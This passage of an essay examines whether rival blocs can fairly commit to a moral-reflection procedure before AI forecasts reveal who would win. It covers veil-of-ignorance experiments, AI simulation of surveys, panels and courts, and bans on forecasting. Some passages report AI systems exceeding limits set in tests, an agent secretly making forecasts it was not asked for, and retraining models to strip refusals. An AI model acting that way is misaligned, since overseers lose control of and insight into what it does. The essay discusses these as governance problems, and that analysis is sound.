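The larger studies give better estimates. The first study's estimate was 9.3, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. The fifth study suggests that a veil works less well when people see only a chart of who gets what, without a description of the principle in words. A table of ratings for procedures X, Y and Z is much like such a chart.

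Weidinger and colleagues think concern for fairness explains the choices better than dislike of risk. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their decision accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for 6.5%. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off may call that fair. People behind the veil preferred to help the worst-off even when they knew the other players were bots, to whom fairness hardly matters.

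These results seem to support Rawls, whereas Huang, Greene and Bazerman's support Harsanyi and the students' choices support neither. The results differ partly because the experiments offered different options. Most student groups wanted a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total, but participants in the harvesting game could not choose that combination. In the car dilemma, somebody dies whatever the car does, so protecting the worst-off person is no reason to prefer the passenger. A veil can remove a party's motive to favour itself, but what people choose behind it also depends on who decides the options.

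### Support after people learn their position

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues randomly gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some participants now stood to lose by repeating their choice, such as someone with a poor field who had chosen to help the worst-off and then received a rich field. Among people in this position in the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil chose to help the worst-off again, compared with 30% in the control group.

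The gap between 66% and 30% may partly reflect who chose to help the worst-off in each group, rather than loyalty created by the veil. In the control group, some people with poor fields had chosen that principle because they knew it would benefit them, and the same motive led them to switch once they had a rich field. The veil group probably contained fewer such people, because nobody in it knew which principle would benefit them.

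The veil did not preserve support for the highest total. Among people who had chosen that principle and would now lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group chose it again. This is a problem for a high-average bargain like W. C's members might accept W while they did not know their position, but most would reject it afterwards if they behaved like these participants.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested support for a rule by making people live under it. In 28 of their experiments, participants corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons and earned money for each mistake they found. The experimenters then taxed the better-paid members of each group to support the others, and repeated the process twice. Eighteen groups had chosen their own principle, and the experimenters had imposed a guaranteed minimum on the other ten.

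Of 105 participants whose rankings were compared, 68 ranked the guaranteed minimum first before the work began and 66 at the end. People who paid the tax supported it about as steadily as people who received the money. Satisfaction hardly changed either. Of 101 people, 58 never changed their rating, 21 ended more satisfied and 18 ended less satisfied.

Taking part in the choice seemed to make people more confident in their rankings. At the end, confidence averaged 4.13 among people who had chosen a principle and 3.67 among people who had one imposed on them. The groups that chose had also spent time discussing the principles, so the vote itself may not explain the difference. The experimenters collected the tax, so nobody had an opportunity to keep the money. Evidence of steady support for an enforced rule is useful, but the blocs may have nobody to enforce theirs.

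### Breaking the rule without penalty

Rawls expected a sense of justice to keep people loyal to principles they had chosen fairly. *Contractarian Compliance and the 'Sense of Justice'* (Sacconi, Faillo and Ottone, 2011) turned this idea into a model that experiments could test. In this kind of model, people care about money and about conforming to a rule they helped choose. The wish to conform can outweigh the money only if they expect the others to comply and think the others expect the same of them.

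The main test is an experiment with 332 students in Milan and Trento, reported in *The social contract in the lab* (Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, 2015). Groups of four divided 60 tokens, worth €30 in all. Three active players each privately asked for 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth, who had no say, received whatever was left. If all three asked for 15, everyone got €7.50. If all three asked for 20, they got €10 each and the fourth player got nothing.

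In the baseline condition, students just played the game. In the other conditions, they first had to agree unanimously on a division rule without knowing which of them would be the powerless player. The computer then assigned the roles, and the active players could ignore the agreement. In two conditions, the researchers also moved one active player from each group to another group before play. In one of these, only the newcomer knew the other group's rule. In the second, both sides knew each other's rule.

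| Condition | Active players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 42 | Under 5% asked for the equal share |
| Agreement, same group | 54 | 46% asked for the equal share, and about half kept the agreed rule |
| Agreement, one player moved, only the newcomer informed | 66 | 39% kept the agreed rule |
| Agreement, one player moved, both sides informed | 87 | 44% kept the agreed rule |

All 69 groups that had to agree did so, and 63 of them chose equal shares. They had little reason to refuse, because a group that failed to agree got only a €3 attendance fee, while a player who signed could still take the maximum afterwards. Even so, the agreement reduced the share of players who asked for 20 tokens, from about 74% without one to 37% with one. A purely selfish player would have asked for 20 in both conditions, since the game was played only once and nobody could punish a breach.

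Based on the requests in the table, the powerless player would still get only about €4 on average with an agreement, compared with about €1 without one, although nearly every group had promised €7.50. If each active player kept the rule half the time, independently of the others, all three would keep it in only one group out of eight. An agreement among the blocs that fails as soon as one leaves would need a much higher rate of compliance.

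Players who expected the others to ask for 15 mostly asked for 15 themselves. Once Faillo and colleagues accounted for these expectations, the agreement had no significant effect of its own. They conclude that an agreement works by making people expect one another to comply. The overview *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice* describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Sacconi and Faillo.

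One weakness of this explanation is that players reported their expectations after making their requests, so someone who had just taken 20 tokens had a reason to claim that everyone else would do the same. Faillo and colleagues tested whether requests influenced reported expectations and found no effect, but their comparison of the first two conditions had only 96 active players. If the explanation is right, even a wrong forecast that A will leave would do damage, because B and C would expect A to break the agreement and would be less willing to keep it themselves.

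The results for players who changed groups matter for any agreement that has to outlast the people who made it. Compliance was lower in groups with a newcomer, even when everyone knew that the newcomer came from a group with the same rule. Faillo and colleagues infer that people want to know that the others took part in the same agreement. The difference in compliance is only about six to eleven percentage points, but the newcomers in the experiment arrived within minutes, whereas a long reflection would pass to people whose distant ancestors had made the agreement.

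The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the veil. Students in the baseline condition had neither a veil nor an agreement, so the agreement alone might have produced the improvement. To separate the two effects, researchers would also need groups that agreed on a rule when they already knew their roles.

Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021), in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements*, applied the same approach to obligations between generations. Their participants played a sequential game, in which each player's choices affect those who play later. Behind the veil, participants readily agreed on a sustainable path, but even small incentives to defect could undermine compliance afterwards. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, nearly everyone accepted a fair rule but only about half kept it.

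### How far the blocs resemble the participants

An active player in the Milan and Trento experiment gained €2.50, a third of the agreed share, by asking for 20 tokens instead of 15. Bloc A would gain 4 points, 80% of its agreed 5, by leaving Z for X, and the points represent the whole future. People might break agreements more often when they have more to gain, but they might also take a promise about the future of humanity more seriously than one about a few euros. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

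The participants were also individuals spending their own winnings. A government or company decides on behalf of other people, who may replace a leader for keeping a promise that hurts their interests. But courts and rival factions can also make its promises harder to break. The students also disagreed about money, not about right and wrong as the blocs do. A student who lost €2.50 by complying had no reason to think the other players would use it to do something terrible.

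Almost all these experiments impose seat ignorance, but withholding forecasts would leave the blocs in outcome ignorance. People who choose fairly when they can compare all the results may not do so when they can't see any results.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's spelling experiments come closest to the blocs' situation. The groups that chose their own principle knew they would have to work, but not what the work would be. One participant was confident of earning well in ordinary life but realised that the experiment might require other skills. If the experimenters had announced the spelling task beforehand, good spellers could have guessed that they would pay the tax and argued against a generous minimum. An outcome forecast would give A the same kind of information about a reflection procedure. The experimenters never told a comparison group about the task before it chose, so they did not measure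 how much knowing would have changed the choice.

None of the experiments described above asked people to choose a procedure for settling a moral disagreement, or compared people who had seen a forecast of its verdict with people who had not. Researchers could run such an experiment fairly cheaply by recruiting groups divided over a real question, such as euthanasia, and asking each group to choose between a vote of all its members and a decision by a randomly selected panel. Half the groups would see a forecast of what each procedure would decide before choosing, and the rest would see it only afterwards. The researchers could count how many groups in each condition agreed on a procedure, and how many members tried to withdraw once they knew they would lose.

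## Measurements: how well AI systems can forecast human deliberation

An experiment like that would need forecasts good enough to show people. Early commitment, by contrast, must happen while nobody can predict the verdicts well, so that the parties can agree in shared ignorance. Researchers have measured how well AI systems predict survey answers, group discussions and court rulings. Nobody has held a moral reflection lasting years, so nobody has tested a forecast of one.

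### An early attempt

The research organisation Ought and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to train algorithms to predict what people would conclude after careful thought. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), they collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Participants estimated the probability that each claim was true, first within seconds and then again with more time. Some claims came from politicians, and participants could check them online. Others called for rough arithmetic, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Even the slowest judgments took at most eight minutes.

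The researchers scored each algorithm by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the probability it predicted and the one the person gave. Always predicting 50% scored 0.137 on the political claims and 0.138 on the arithmetic. The best algorithm reduced this to 0.123 and 0.098. It used only other people's answers to the same question, ignoring the question's content and who was answering. It was therefore useless for questions that nobody had answered before, and a long reflection would raise many of them.

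Evans and colleagues blamed their data. Extra time had changed people's answers less than the researchers had hoped, and they could not separate real differences between people from noise. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), slides about the work, the presenter joked that the project had spent a million dollars without producing a conference paper. The project page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, now lists the data-collection app as discontinued.

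### Simulating individuals

Language models have since made it possible to predict answers to new questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of 2026, for every simulation in the table except the specially trained one.

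| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
| AI with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller AI model with the same information, trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

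*Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how people would judge Canada's AI strategy, repeats a well-known figure from the study's earlier version, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. This way of scoring makes any method look good, since with the current figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency a method closes. The interview closes half of it, and the specially trained model closes nearly four-fifths.

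Knowing more about people did not improve predictions of how they would behave in games played for real money. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to maximising their earnings. Forecasts of whether a bloc would keep an agreement may therefore be less reliable than forecasts of what its members think.

When an AI system forecasts a vote, it matters more that its mistakes cancel out than that it is right about each person. Suppose 60 of an assembly's 100 members favour procedure X, and the system misreads a quarter of the members. If it misreads supporters and opponents at the same rate, it predicts 55 votes for X, which is still a majority. If all 25 mistakes concern supporters, it predicts only 35 votes and the wrong winner. Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers together removed only about half of the bias in the simulated averages.

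### Simulating a group that deliberates

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the members before they received any information, after they had studied the material, and after a three-day session. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) recreated the panel with six AI models in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They built 498 simulated members from records of the first survey, each with a real person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and had them debate in groups of six.

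Among the real members who had chosen a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at first, 59.3% after studying the material, and 59.2% at the end. In the six simulated panels, initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. All six ended with a majority for halting, with support for resuming between 31% and 49%. Someone who assumed that the first survey's result would stand would have been about two points off and predicted the correct majority.

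When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, all of them recalled that the real panel had recommended resuming, but the simulations still reached the opposite result. The simulated panels also reached similar final positions when members could not see one another's contributions, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on discussion. Errors were already present before any debate. On eight questions from Korean national surveys, one model's simulated citizens were off by an average of 31 percentage points, while guessing an even split every time would have been off by only about 9.

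Simulated groups also agree too often. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 real discussions of a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member began with one real participant's answer. Among the 45 groups in which every real participant had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated versions in the model's ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words, 74% of all the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. A forecaster who relied on such simulations might tell the blocs to expect a unanimous verdict from an assembly that would split.

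These errors have no simple correction. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that simulated versions of 341 people gave way to others' opinions more readily than the real people did. But Jang and colleagues' simulated members were less likely to change sides when an argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. *DEBATE* (2025), which covers 2,788 people in 697 groups, found that training on real discussions brought simulated groups closer to the human level of agreement, though the models still got some changes of opinion wrong. Citizens' assemblies offer much less material to train on. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) compares AI deliberation with surveys of 407 members of twelve assemblies, and notes that twelve topics allow little replication.

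A determined forecaster could probably forecast more accurately than these tests suggest. Jang and colleagues knew only five facts about each member besides that member's first answer, and they switched off the models' reasoning modes. They also replaced three days of expert presentations and moderated discussion with summaries and three short rounds of debate. A bloc could interview the real members for two hours each and combine the simulation with ordinary polling.

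### Predicting judges

The best results come from courts. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on the United States Supreme Court's 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. For each case, the model used information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse.

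| Forecast for the 2024 term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd on a forecasting site | 81% | 76% |

The Court decided fewer than sixty cases that term, so the model's lead in the last column amounts to about five cases over the crude guess and about three over the human crowd, which could read commentary and wait until just before the decision to predict. The model's probabilities were also informative, with a mean squared error on votes of 0.17, compared with about 0.23 for giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal.

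The model correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, although these are often the most controversial of the year. Stiglitz thinks these cases tend to divide the justices along familiar ideological lines. If so, a moral controversy may be easier to predict than a technical dispute when the forecaster knows the judges' convictions.

Forecasting a Supreme Court decision still differs greatly from forecasting moral reflection. The model predicts one of two outcomes after both sides have finished their arguments, and it has learned from about a thousand earlier decisions. Stiglitz explains that the task is still hard because politics and the Court change from year to year, the justices influence one another, and the Court makes law as well as applying it. Participants in a long reflection would change far more than the justices do in a term, and a forecaster would have no earlier long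 reflections to learn from.

### Predictions that change the result

A forecast can also affect the people it describes. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with 1,305 people using Newcomb's paradox. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The contents are already fixed when the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who thinks the system can foresee their choice may take only Box B, expecting it to contain $3.

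No AI system made a prediction in any of the four studies. In the second, 45% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they believed a random generator had filled the box. Across the first two studies, a supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B, and so giving up the sure dollar, by 3.39. Naito and Shirado call this effect predictive binding. Supposed predictions by human experts had this effect too. In everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, 11% of choices followed the same pattern without a prediction, compared with 27% with an AI prediction and 37% with a human expert's.

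In the last study, participants played five rounds against a system that made the same prediction for each of them every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that people who kept finding Box B empty had good reason to start taking both boxes, as the system had predicted.

These experiments show that people may choose differently because they believe a forecast exists, even if they don't know its contents. The experiments don't show how assembly members would react to a published forecast, which would not affect their pay. Some members might stop arguing for a side that was forecast to lose, and others might try to prove the AI system wrong.

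Either reaction could matter in a close vote. Suppose 52% of an assembly would vote for X over Y if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast moves 3% of the members towards the predicted winner. X then gets 55% if the forecast predicts X and 49% if it predicts Y. Either forecast would come true, so the forecaster can choose the verdict. If the same members instead move away from the predicted winner, either forecast would be false. A private forecast that X will win would still be correct, and bloc A only needs a private forecast to decide which procedure to support.

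AI systems can also influence opinion by talking to people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analyses 4,088 conversations with a language model and finds that people's answers to policy questions moved by roughly one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of this movement is probably inconsistency, since people seldom give exactly the same answer twice. Still, if assembly members consulted an AI adviser, its maker could forecast their verdict and also help bring it about.

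### Protecting a reflection and computing its result

A long reflection would need protection from disasters and from manipulation, and an AI system might provide it. Sceptics argue that any system able to do this well could already compute much of the reflection's result.

Their argument starts from the need to keep out bad influences without keeping out good ones. Suppose a gifted speaker is winning people over to bloc B's view. The system should intervene if the speaker is manipulating them, but not if the speaker has found a good argument. Or suppose people who dislike posting their opinions online complain that this gives them too little influence. The system has to decide whether to compensate them. To get such decisions right, it must understand how people ought to change their minds and roughly where each influence would lead them. A system that understood this could apply it directly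 to people's present values, without centuries of debate.

The sceptics add that if the system corrects every unfair influence, its own judgements largely determine the verdict, and the participants are acting out something like coherent extrapolated volition. They also argue that if it seldom intervenes, an influence that everyone would regret may decide the future.

This is a strong argument against a guardian that polices persuasion, but a weaker one against a guardian that only prevents wars and pandemics, because it could do that with little understanding of moral reasoning. A guardian could also enforce simple rules, such as equal speaking time, without knowing how the deliberation will turn out, but these rules would not stop all manipulation.

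Another reply is that checking an argument is often easier than finding one. A teacher can mark a proof they could not have discovered, and an AI system might recognise a good moral argument when somebody presents it. It could then protect the reflection without knowing what it would conclude. This reply depends on AI systems remaining much better at judging moral arguments than at inventing them.

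An approximate forecast would be enough to end the blocs' ignorance. If shortened simulations showed that 70% of long reflections end in A's favour, A would have a reason to support a long reflection. Whoever operated the system could find this out first. People might still want to reach the conclusion themselves, even if someone could predict it. That is a good reason to hold the reflection, but it would not make the choice of procedure impartial again.

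### Why a long reflection might stay unpredictable

Small events could send a reflection in different directions. Suppose any error in a forecaster's description of the starting point doubles every ten years. An error of one part in a thousand would then make the forecast useless after about a century, and a description a thousand times more precise would delay this by only another century. Nobody knows whether moral opinion behaves this way. Different paths might instead lead to the same conclusion, in which case a forecaster could predict the conclusion without knowing which path the reflection would take.

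Errors also accumulate if each decision sets the terms of the next. A model that got 82% of rulings right, as Stiglitz's did, would have only about a 2% chance of predicting twenty such rulings in a row, assuming independent errors. But many simulations could still reveal the odds, and the blocs would face a fair lottery only if the odds were even.

New arguments are a more serious obstacle, because a forecaster cannot predict the exact content of a new argument without having already thought of it. To forecast a thousand years of reflection, an AI system would have to discover many of the considerations people would find in that time and estimate how people raised in a changed society would respond to them. A system that could do moral philosophy much faster than people might manage some of this. The survey and court results provide little evidence about when that will be possible, because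 they concern familiar kinds of question.

Participants would also use their own AI systems. A forecaster would have to predict what those systems would say and how people would respond to them and to rival forecasts. No computer can fully simulate, ahead of time, a society that contains many equally powerful computers. The forecaster would have to take shortcuts, which might miss whatever changed people's minds.

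### Which procedures lose shared ignorance first

Nobody can still predict the outcome of a long reflection, but decisions by small groups of known people are now partly predictable. A permanent ethics council whose members had published hundreds of rulings would be about as easy to study as the Supreme Court. Its most divisive rulings might be the easiest to predict.

Short citizens' assemblies come next, and at present ordinary polls do more than simulations to make their outcomes predictable. In the Shin-Kori case, a survey of the members before they deliberated was enough to predict which side would win. One case is not enough to establish how often this works, and polls are less informative when opinion is evenly divided, many members are undecided, or the evidence is new to them.

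A computed extrapolation could go from unpredictable to fully known very quickly. Forecasters have little evidence until someone has written the program. Once the program works, the people who control it can do a complete trial run and see the result before anyone else. Early versions might reveal the likely result. A long reflection should stay unpredictable the longest, although forecasters might learn fairly soon who would dominate its first few decades.

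This uneven timing matters because one reliable forecast is enough to revive the blocs' dispute. If A learns that a citizens' assembly would give it 9, it will insist on the assembly even if the other results are still unknown, and B, which would get 1, will refuse. The blocs would therefore have to commit before anyone can reliably forecast the result of the most predictable procedure on their list.

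They may have even less time if they trust forecasts too readily, because a bloc that believes a worthless forecast has the same motive to fight over the procedure as one with a good forecast. Participants in Naito and Shirado's second study had no information about the AI system's accuracy, yet on average they estimated that it was right about 62% of the time.

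## Observation: bans on forecasting, and what a ban on AI forecasts would need

If forecasts might arrive before the blocs are ready to commit, governments could ban the forecasts. Existing restrictions on other predictions give some idea of how well this would work. France makes it a crime to predict how a named judge will rule. Many countries stop the media from publishing polls just before an election, and several limit how insurers may use genetic test results.

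### France's ban on profiling judges

A French law of 2016 required the courts to make their decisions freely available online. Courts had previously published only a selection, but the new system should eventually release about two million decisions a year, most of them with the judges' names. This would let anyone study how each judge tends to rule. Deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed an amendment to prevent this, and it became law in March 2019. It forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices.

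*Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025) gives the penalty as up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Daniel Ludet, an honorary judge of France's highest civil and criminal court, chaired a working group that reviewed the system for the justice minister. People who spoke to the group feared that litigants would use judges' profiles to seek out a sympathetic court, and that judges who knew about their own profiles would feel less free to decide each case as they saw fit.

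The law's wording covers even a lawyer who builds a judge's profile for private use, although ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* describes it as a ban on publication. In practice, the law seems to have restrained publishers much more than private users. Ludet's group heard more than 60 people and found that legal publishers and technology companies avoid profiling judges, but concluded that others continue to do it discreetly, sometimes with just a search engine. USM (2025), a union of judges, likewise complained that anyone can still build statistical models from judges' names despite the offence.

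The group found no prosecutions and took this as a sign that the offence is ineffective. This is weak evidence by itself, since there would also be no prosecutions if everyone obeyed, and the group did not count secret profiles. But the group also described scoring judges as technologically trivial and found no real system for checking compliance. It also doubted that stronger penalties would much affect people who break the law from abroad.

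The ban works on companies because they have to advertise what they sell. A product that ranks judges by name is easy to recognise, and a French company that sells one has an address and assets in France. A law firm that keeps a private spreadsheet is much harder to catch.

Almost all of Ludet's group wanted to remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from the public database and keep the offence. Publishers and researchers could obtain fuller versions under contract. The group justified this mainly as a precaution. It had found only one confirmed case in which the database itself led to a confrontation, when other holidaymakers recognised a judge and demanded that he explain his decisions. Some unions of judges and lawyers objected that names help citizens hold judges to account and help litigants challenge a judge who may be biased.

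In 2026 the government tried to hide the names through Article 10 of its criminal justice bill, which covered both the public database and copies of decisions given to third parties (Assemblée nationale). The upper house exempted lawyers. In *Amendement N° 6*, Houlié (2026) then proposed deleting the article, arguing that decisions without names would be harder to understand and analyse. The deputies agreed and passed the bill on 7 July without the plan to hide the names (Tahiti Infos, *Justice criminelle*, 2026). A joint committee of both houses then had to settle the wording, and the upper house adopted the final text on 9 July (Sénat, *Projet de loi sur la justice criminelle et le respect des victimes*, 2026).

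Other countries have made forecasting harder by limiting the data. Ludet's group cites estimates that German courts leave 99% of their decisions unpublished, and reports that Spain publishes decisions in a format that is hard to analyse in bulk. The United States has no comparable restriction, and companies there openly sell profiles of judges. The organisers of a citizens' assembly could limit the data by drawing its members at the last moment and keeping their names secret. This would prevent anyone from interviewing the members in advance, but a forecaster could still poll the population they come from.

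### Poll blackouts

An opinion poll forecasts a collective decision, and people may vote differently after seeing it. ARTICLE 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, notes that international law allows some limits on speech to prevent the distortion of political debate before an election. Research Live (2023) reported that 46% of countries restrict the publication of polls before an election, based on WAPOR's *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2023* (2023), which covers 157 countries. In 15% of countries nobody may conduct election polls, and another six countries forbid publication for 30 days or more.

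Most blackouts are much shorter. In WAPOR's *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2017*, a third of 133 countries had a blackout of one to six days, and 32% had none. Frankovic, in *Polling & Politics*, found little overall change across six studies since 1984, but in the few years before she wrote, four times as many countries lengthened their blackouts as shortened them. A presentation for AAPOR (2024), an association of pollsters, gave 2026 as the date of the next study.

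Exit polls, which ask people how they have just voted, are more sensitive because they come close to revealing the result while others are still voting. An older survey reported in the South China Morning Post's *most countries restrict poll data* found 59 countries that allowed exit polls. In 70% of them, the media had to wait until all voting had ended to publish the results, while in 20% they could publish earlier.

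France forbids publishing new polls on the day before a vote and on the day itself, with a fine of up to €75,000. During the first round of the 2012 presidential election, Belgian and Swiss news sites published early estimates before the last French polling stations closed. French social media users passed the figures on, using code names for the candidates.

That leak could affect only the people who had not yet voted. A blackout is fairly practical because publication is easy to see, the restriction is short, and the official count soon makes the forecast useless. A ban on forecasts of moral reflection might have to last for years, until the blocs had committed to a procedure. If the chance of a serious leak is 2% each month, it is about 21% over a year and 91% over ten years.

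Most blackouts also allow private polling, so a campaign with enough money can keep surveying voters and adjust its final advertisements while the voters have no new figures. The AAPOR presentation argued that published polls let citizens check what elites claim about public opinion and help them vote strategically when there are several parties. Citizens lose both benefits during a blackout.

### Genetic tests and insurance

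Limits on the use of genetic tests, by contrast, allow a person to learn about a future illness but restrict what an insurer may do with the information. People can then take medically useful tests without fear of losing insurance. The limits also preserve the sharing of risk between people with good and bad prospects, which Hirshleifer showed early information can destroy.

The rules vary widely, though most recent changes have strengthened them. In the United States, a federal law of 2008 stops health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people but does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Florida extended its own protection to these in 2020. Canada made it a crime in 2017 to require a genetic test, or the disclosure of a result, as a condition of a contract. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of one million Canadian dollars,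 and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2020. Britain relies on a code agreed between the government and the insurance industry, with no criminal penalty. Australia tried a voluntary moratorium, but Monash University researchers who monitored it judged its protection inadequate, and the government announced in 2024 that it would introduce a legal ban.

Insurers are easier to supervise than people who profile judges. They use standard application forms, set prices by written rules and keep records of their decisions, so a regulator can find out whether they asked for a genetic test result. They also can't easily test someone's DNA without that person knowing.

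But customers can act on results they keep to themselves. Suppose 1,000 people each buy £100,000 of life insurance. Ten of them carry a gene that gives them a 50% chance of dying during the policy, and everyone else has a 1% chance. The insurer expects to pay out £1.49 million, so it must charge each customer £1,490 to cover the claims. Now suppose the ten carriers take a private test and buy £400,000 of insurance each. The expected payout rises to £2.99 million, and the price of £100,000 of insurance nearly doubles, to about £2,900. Some healthy customers may then leave, which would push the price up again.

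The British code accounts for this problem by letting an insurer ask about a predictive test for Huntington's disease if the customer wants more than £500,000 of life insurance. This limits how much a customer can gain by keeping a result secret, but it also removes some of the code's protection.

### What the ban would forbid

A forecasting ban could apply to making a forecast, disclosing it or acting on it. Forbidding only disclosure, as most poll blackouts do, would be the easiest to enforce. But each bloc could still forecast in private, so only the blocs with good AI systems would know the results.

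Forbidding a bloc to act on a forecast would resemble the insurance rules, but a breach would be much harder to prove. An insurance regulator can compare thousands of premiums, whereas the blocs choose a procedure only once. A can also defend procedure X with the same arguments for citizens' assemblies that it might have used if it had not seen a forecast. To show that A had relied on a forecast, an investigator would need to know what A would have supported without one.

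Only a ban on making forecasts would keep the blocs in outcome ignorance, and it would have to cover more than AI simulations. In the Korean case described earlier, an ordinary survey of the assembly's members was enough to predict which side would win. A rule that covered only AI would leave this method available to anyone who could reach the members. For a computed extrapolation such as CEV, a complete trial run is a forecast, so the ban would also stop the builders from fully testing the program.

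The blocs would still want to know whether a procedure was broken. They could exempt a small group of auditors from the ban and have them work on isolated computers and report only faults. But those auditors would hold the most valuable secret in the dispute, and one of them could tell A the result in a single word, such as the name of the procedure A should support.

### Moral advice that contains a forecast

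Suppose someone asks an AI adviser whether their views on euthanasia would survive further thought. To help, the adviser has to predict the result of a small reflection: which objections the person has missed, which of these they would find convincing, and what else they would then have to reconsider. If somebody asks the same question about each of an assembly's 100 members, each conversation could be a reasonable use of a moral adviser, but counting the answers is enough to produce an outcome forecast.

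The French law refers to both the purpose and the effect of reusing a judge's name. A forecasting ban based only on purpose would be easy to evade, because A could say that it was studying public opinion or preparing better briefing materials. A ban based on effect would also cover the adviser, a philosopher who works out where an argument leads, and an organiser who checks whether the members will understand the evidence. The French rule has the advantage that an inspector can search for the data it covers, the names of judges and clerks, whereas moral reasoning has no equivalent to search for.

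A narrower rule could forbid anyone to estimate how a specified procedure would decide a question on a published list. People would know what was forbidden, and AI advisers could continue to discuss ethics. But A could describe an imaginary assembly with the same membership and timetable as the real one and ask about that instead. If the rule also covered similar procedures, someone would have to decide which procedures counted as similar.

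Warnings create another gap in a ban. If a citizen warns that an assembly would probably strip a minority of its rights, the blocs need to hear it, but the warning is also a forecast. Exempting such warnings would create an opportunity for abuse, as did the 2004 mailing-list rule on speculation about CEV, which exempted people who wanted to point out a problem.

### Ways to enforce it

Developers could train their AI systems to refuse requests for outcome forecasts. This would stop many casual users and would cost little, but a determined user could divide the request into harmless questions and combine the answers. Some developers also publish their models, and anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. The developers' own staff may have versions without the restriction. Refusals would therefore do least to restrain the blocs with the most money and technical skill.

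An AI system might also make a forecast that nobody asked for. If A tells an AI agent to negotiate the best possible procedure, estimating each procedure's verdict is an obvious first step, and the agent might take it without telling anyone. In 2026, leading developers acknowledged that some of their most capable systems had exceeded the limits set for them during tests. Those limits did not concern moral reflection, so the incidents do not show how often a system would break a forecasting ban. They do show that the ban would need controls outside the system as well as an instruction in its rules.

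A developer can do more with the systems it runs on its own computers. It can write a forecasting ban into its terms of use, keep records and look for accounts that simulate large numbers of people. French publishers obey the profiling law partly because they have a business to lose, and large AI companies are in a similar position. But searching every conversation for forbidden moral predictions would seriously intrude on users' privacy, and the company doing the search would be well placed to make the forecasts itself. Users could also move to a company in another country.

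Governments could monitor large computations instead, since big data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. This might detect an attempt to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, but it would miss a forecast of a citizens' assembly. Suppose a forecaster simulates 500 people over three rounds of debate, and each simulated person reads 5,000 words and writes 300 in every round. That is about eight million words, which a commercial AI service could process very cheaply. Monitoring would therefore give the least protection to the procedures that are easiest to predict.

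As with a broken treaty, a heavier penalty could not make up for a low chance of detection. If A had a one in ten chance of being caught looking in secret and steering the others to X, deterring A would require a penalty of about 37 points, but the scale only goes up to ten.

An international agreement could close some of the gaps that foreign publishers and foreign AI systems would create. Every country with capable AI would have to take part, and inspectors would have to be able to tell a forecast from other work. Each country would also have a reason to forecast in secret while the others obeyed. Governments could more realistically agree to a short ban, for example from the day organisers draw an assembly's members to the day the members vote. This would protect the members from pressure, but it would start too late to keep the blocs ignorant when they choose the procedure.

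### When only A sees the table

Suppose the blocs agree not to forecast, but A forecasts anyway. A sees the original table of ratings, in which X gives A a 9. A then proposes X as a neutral choice and praises the fairness of citizens' assemblies. B and C have seen no forecasts, so they have no selfish reason to refuse.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Total |
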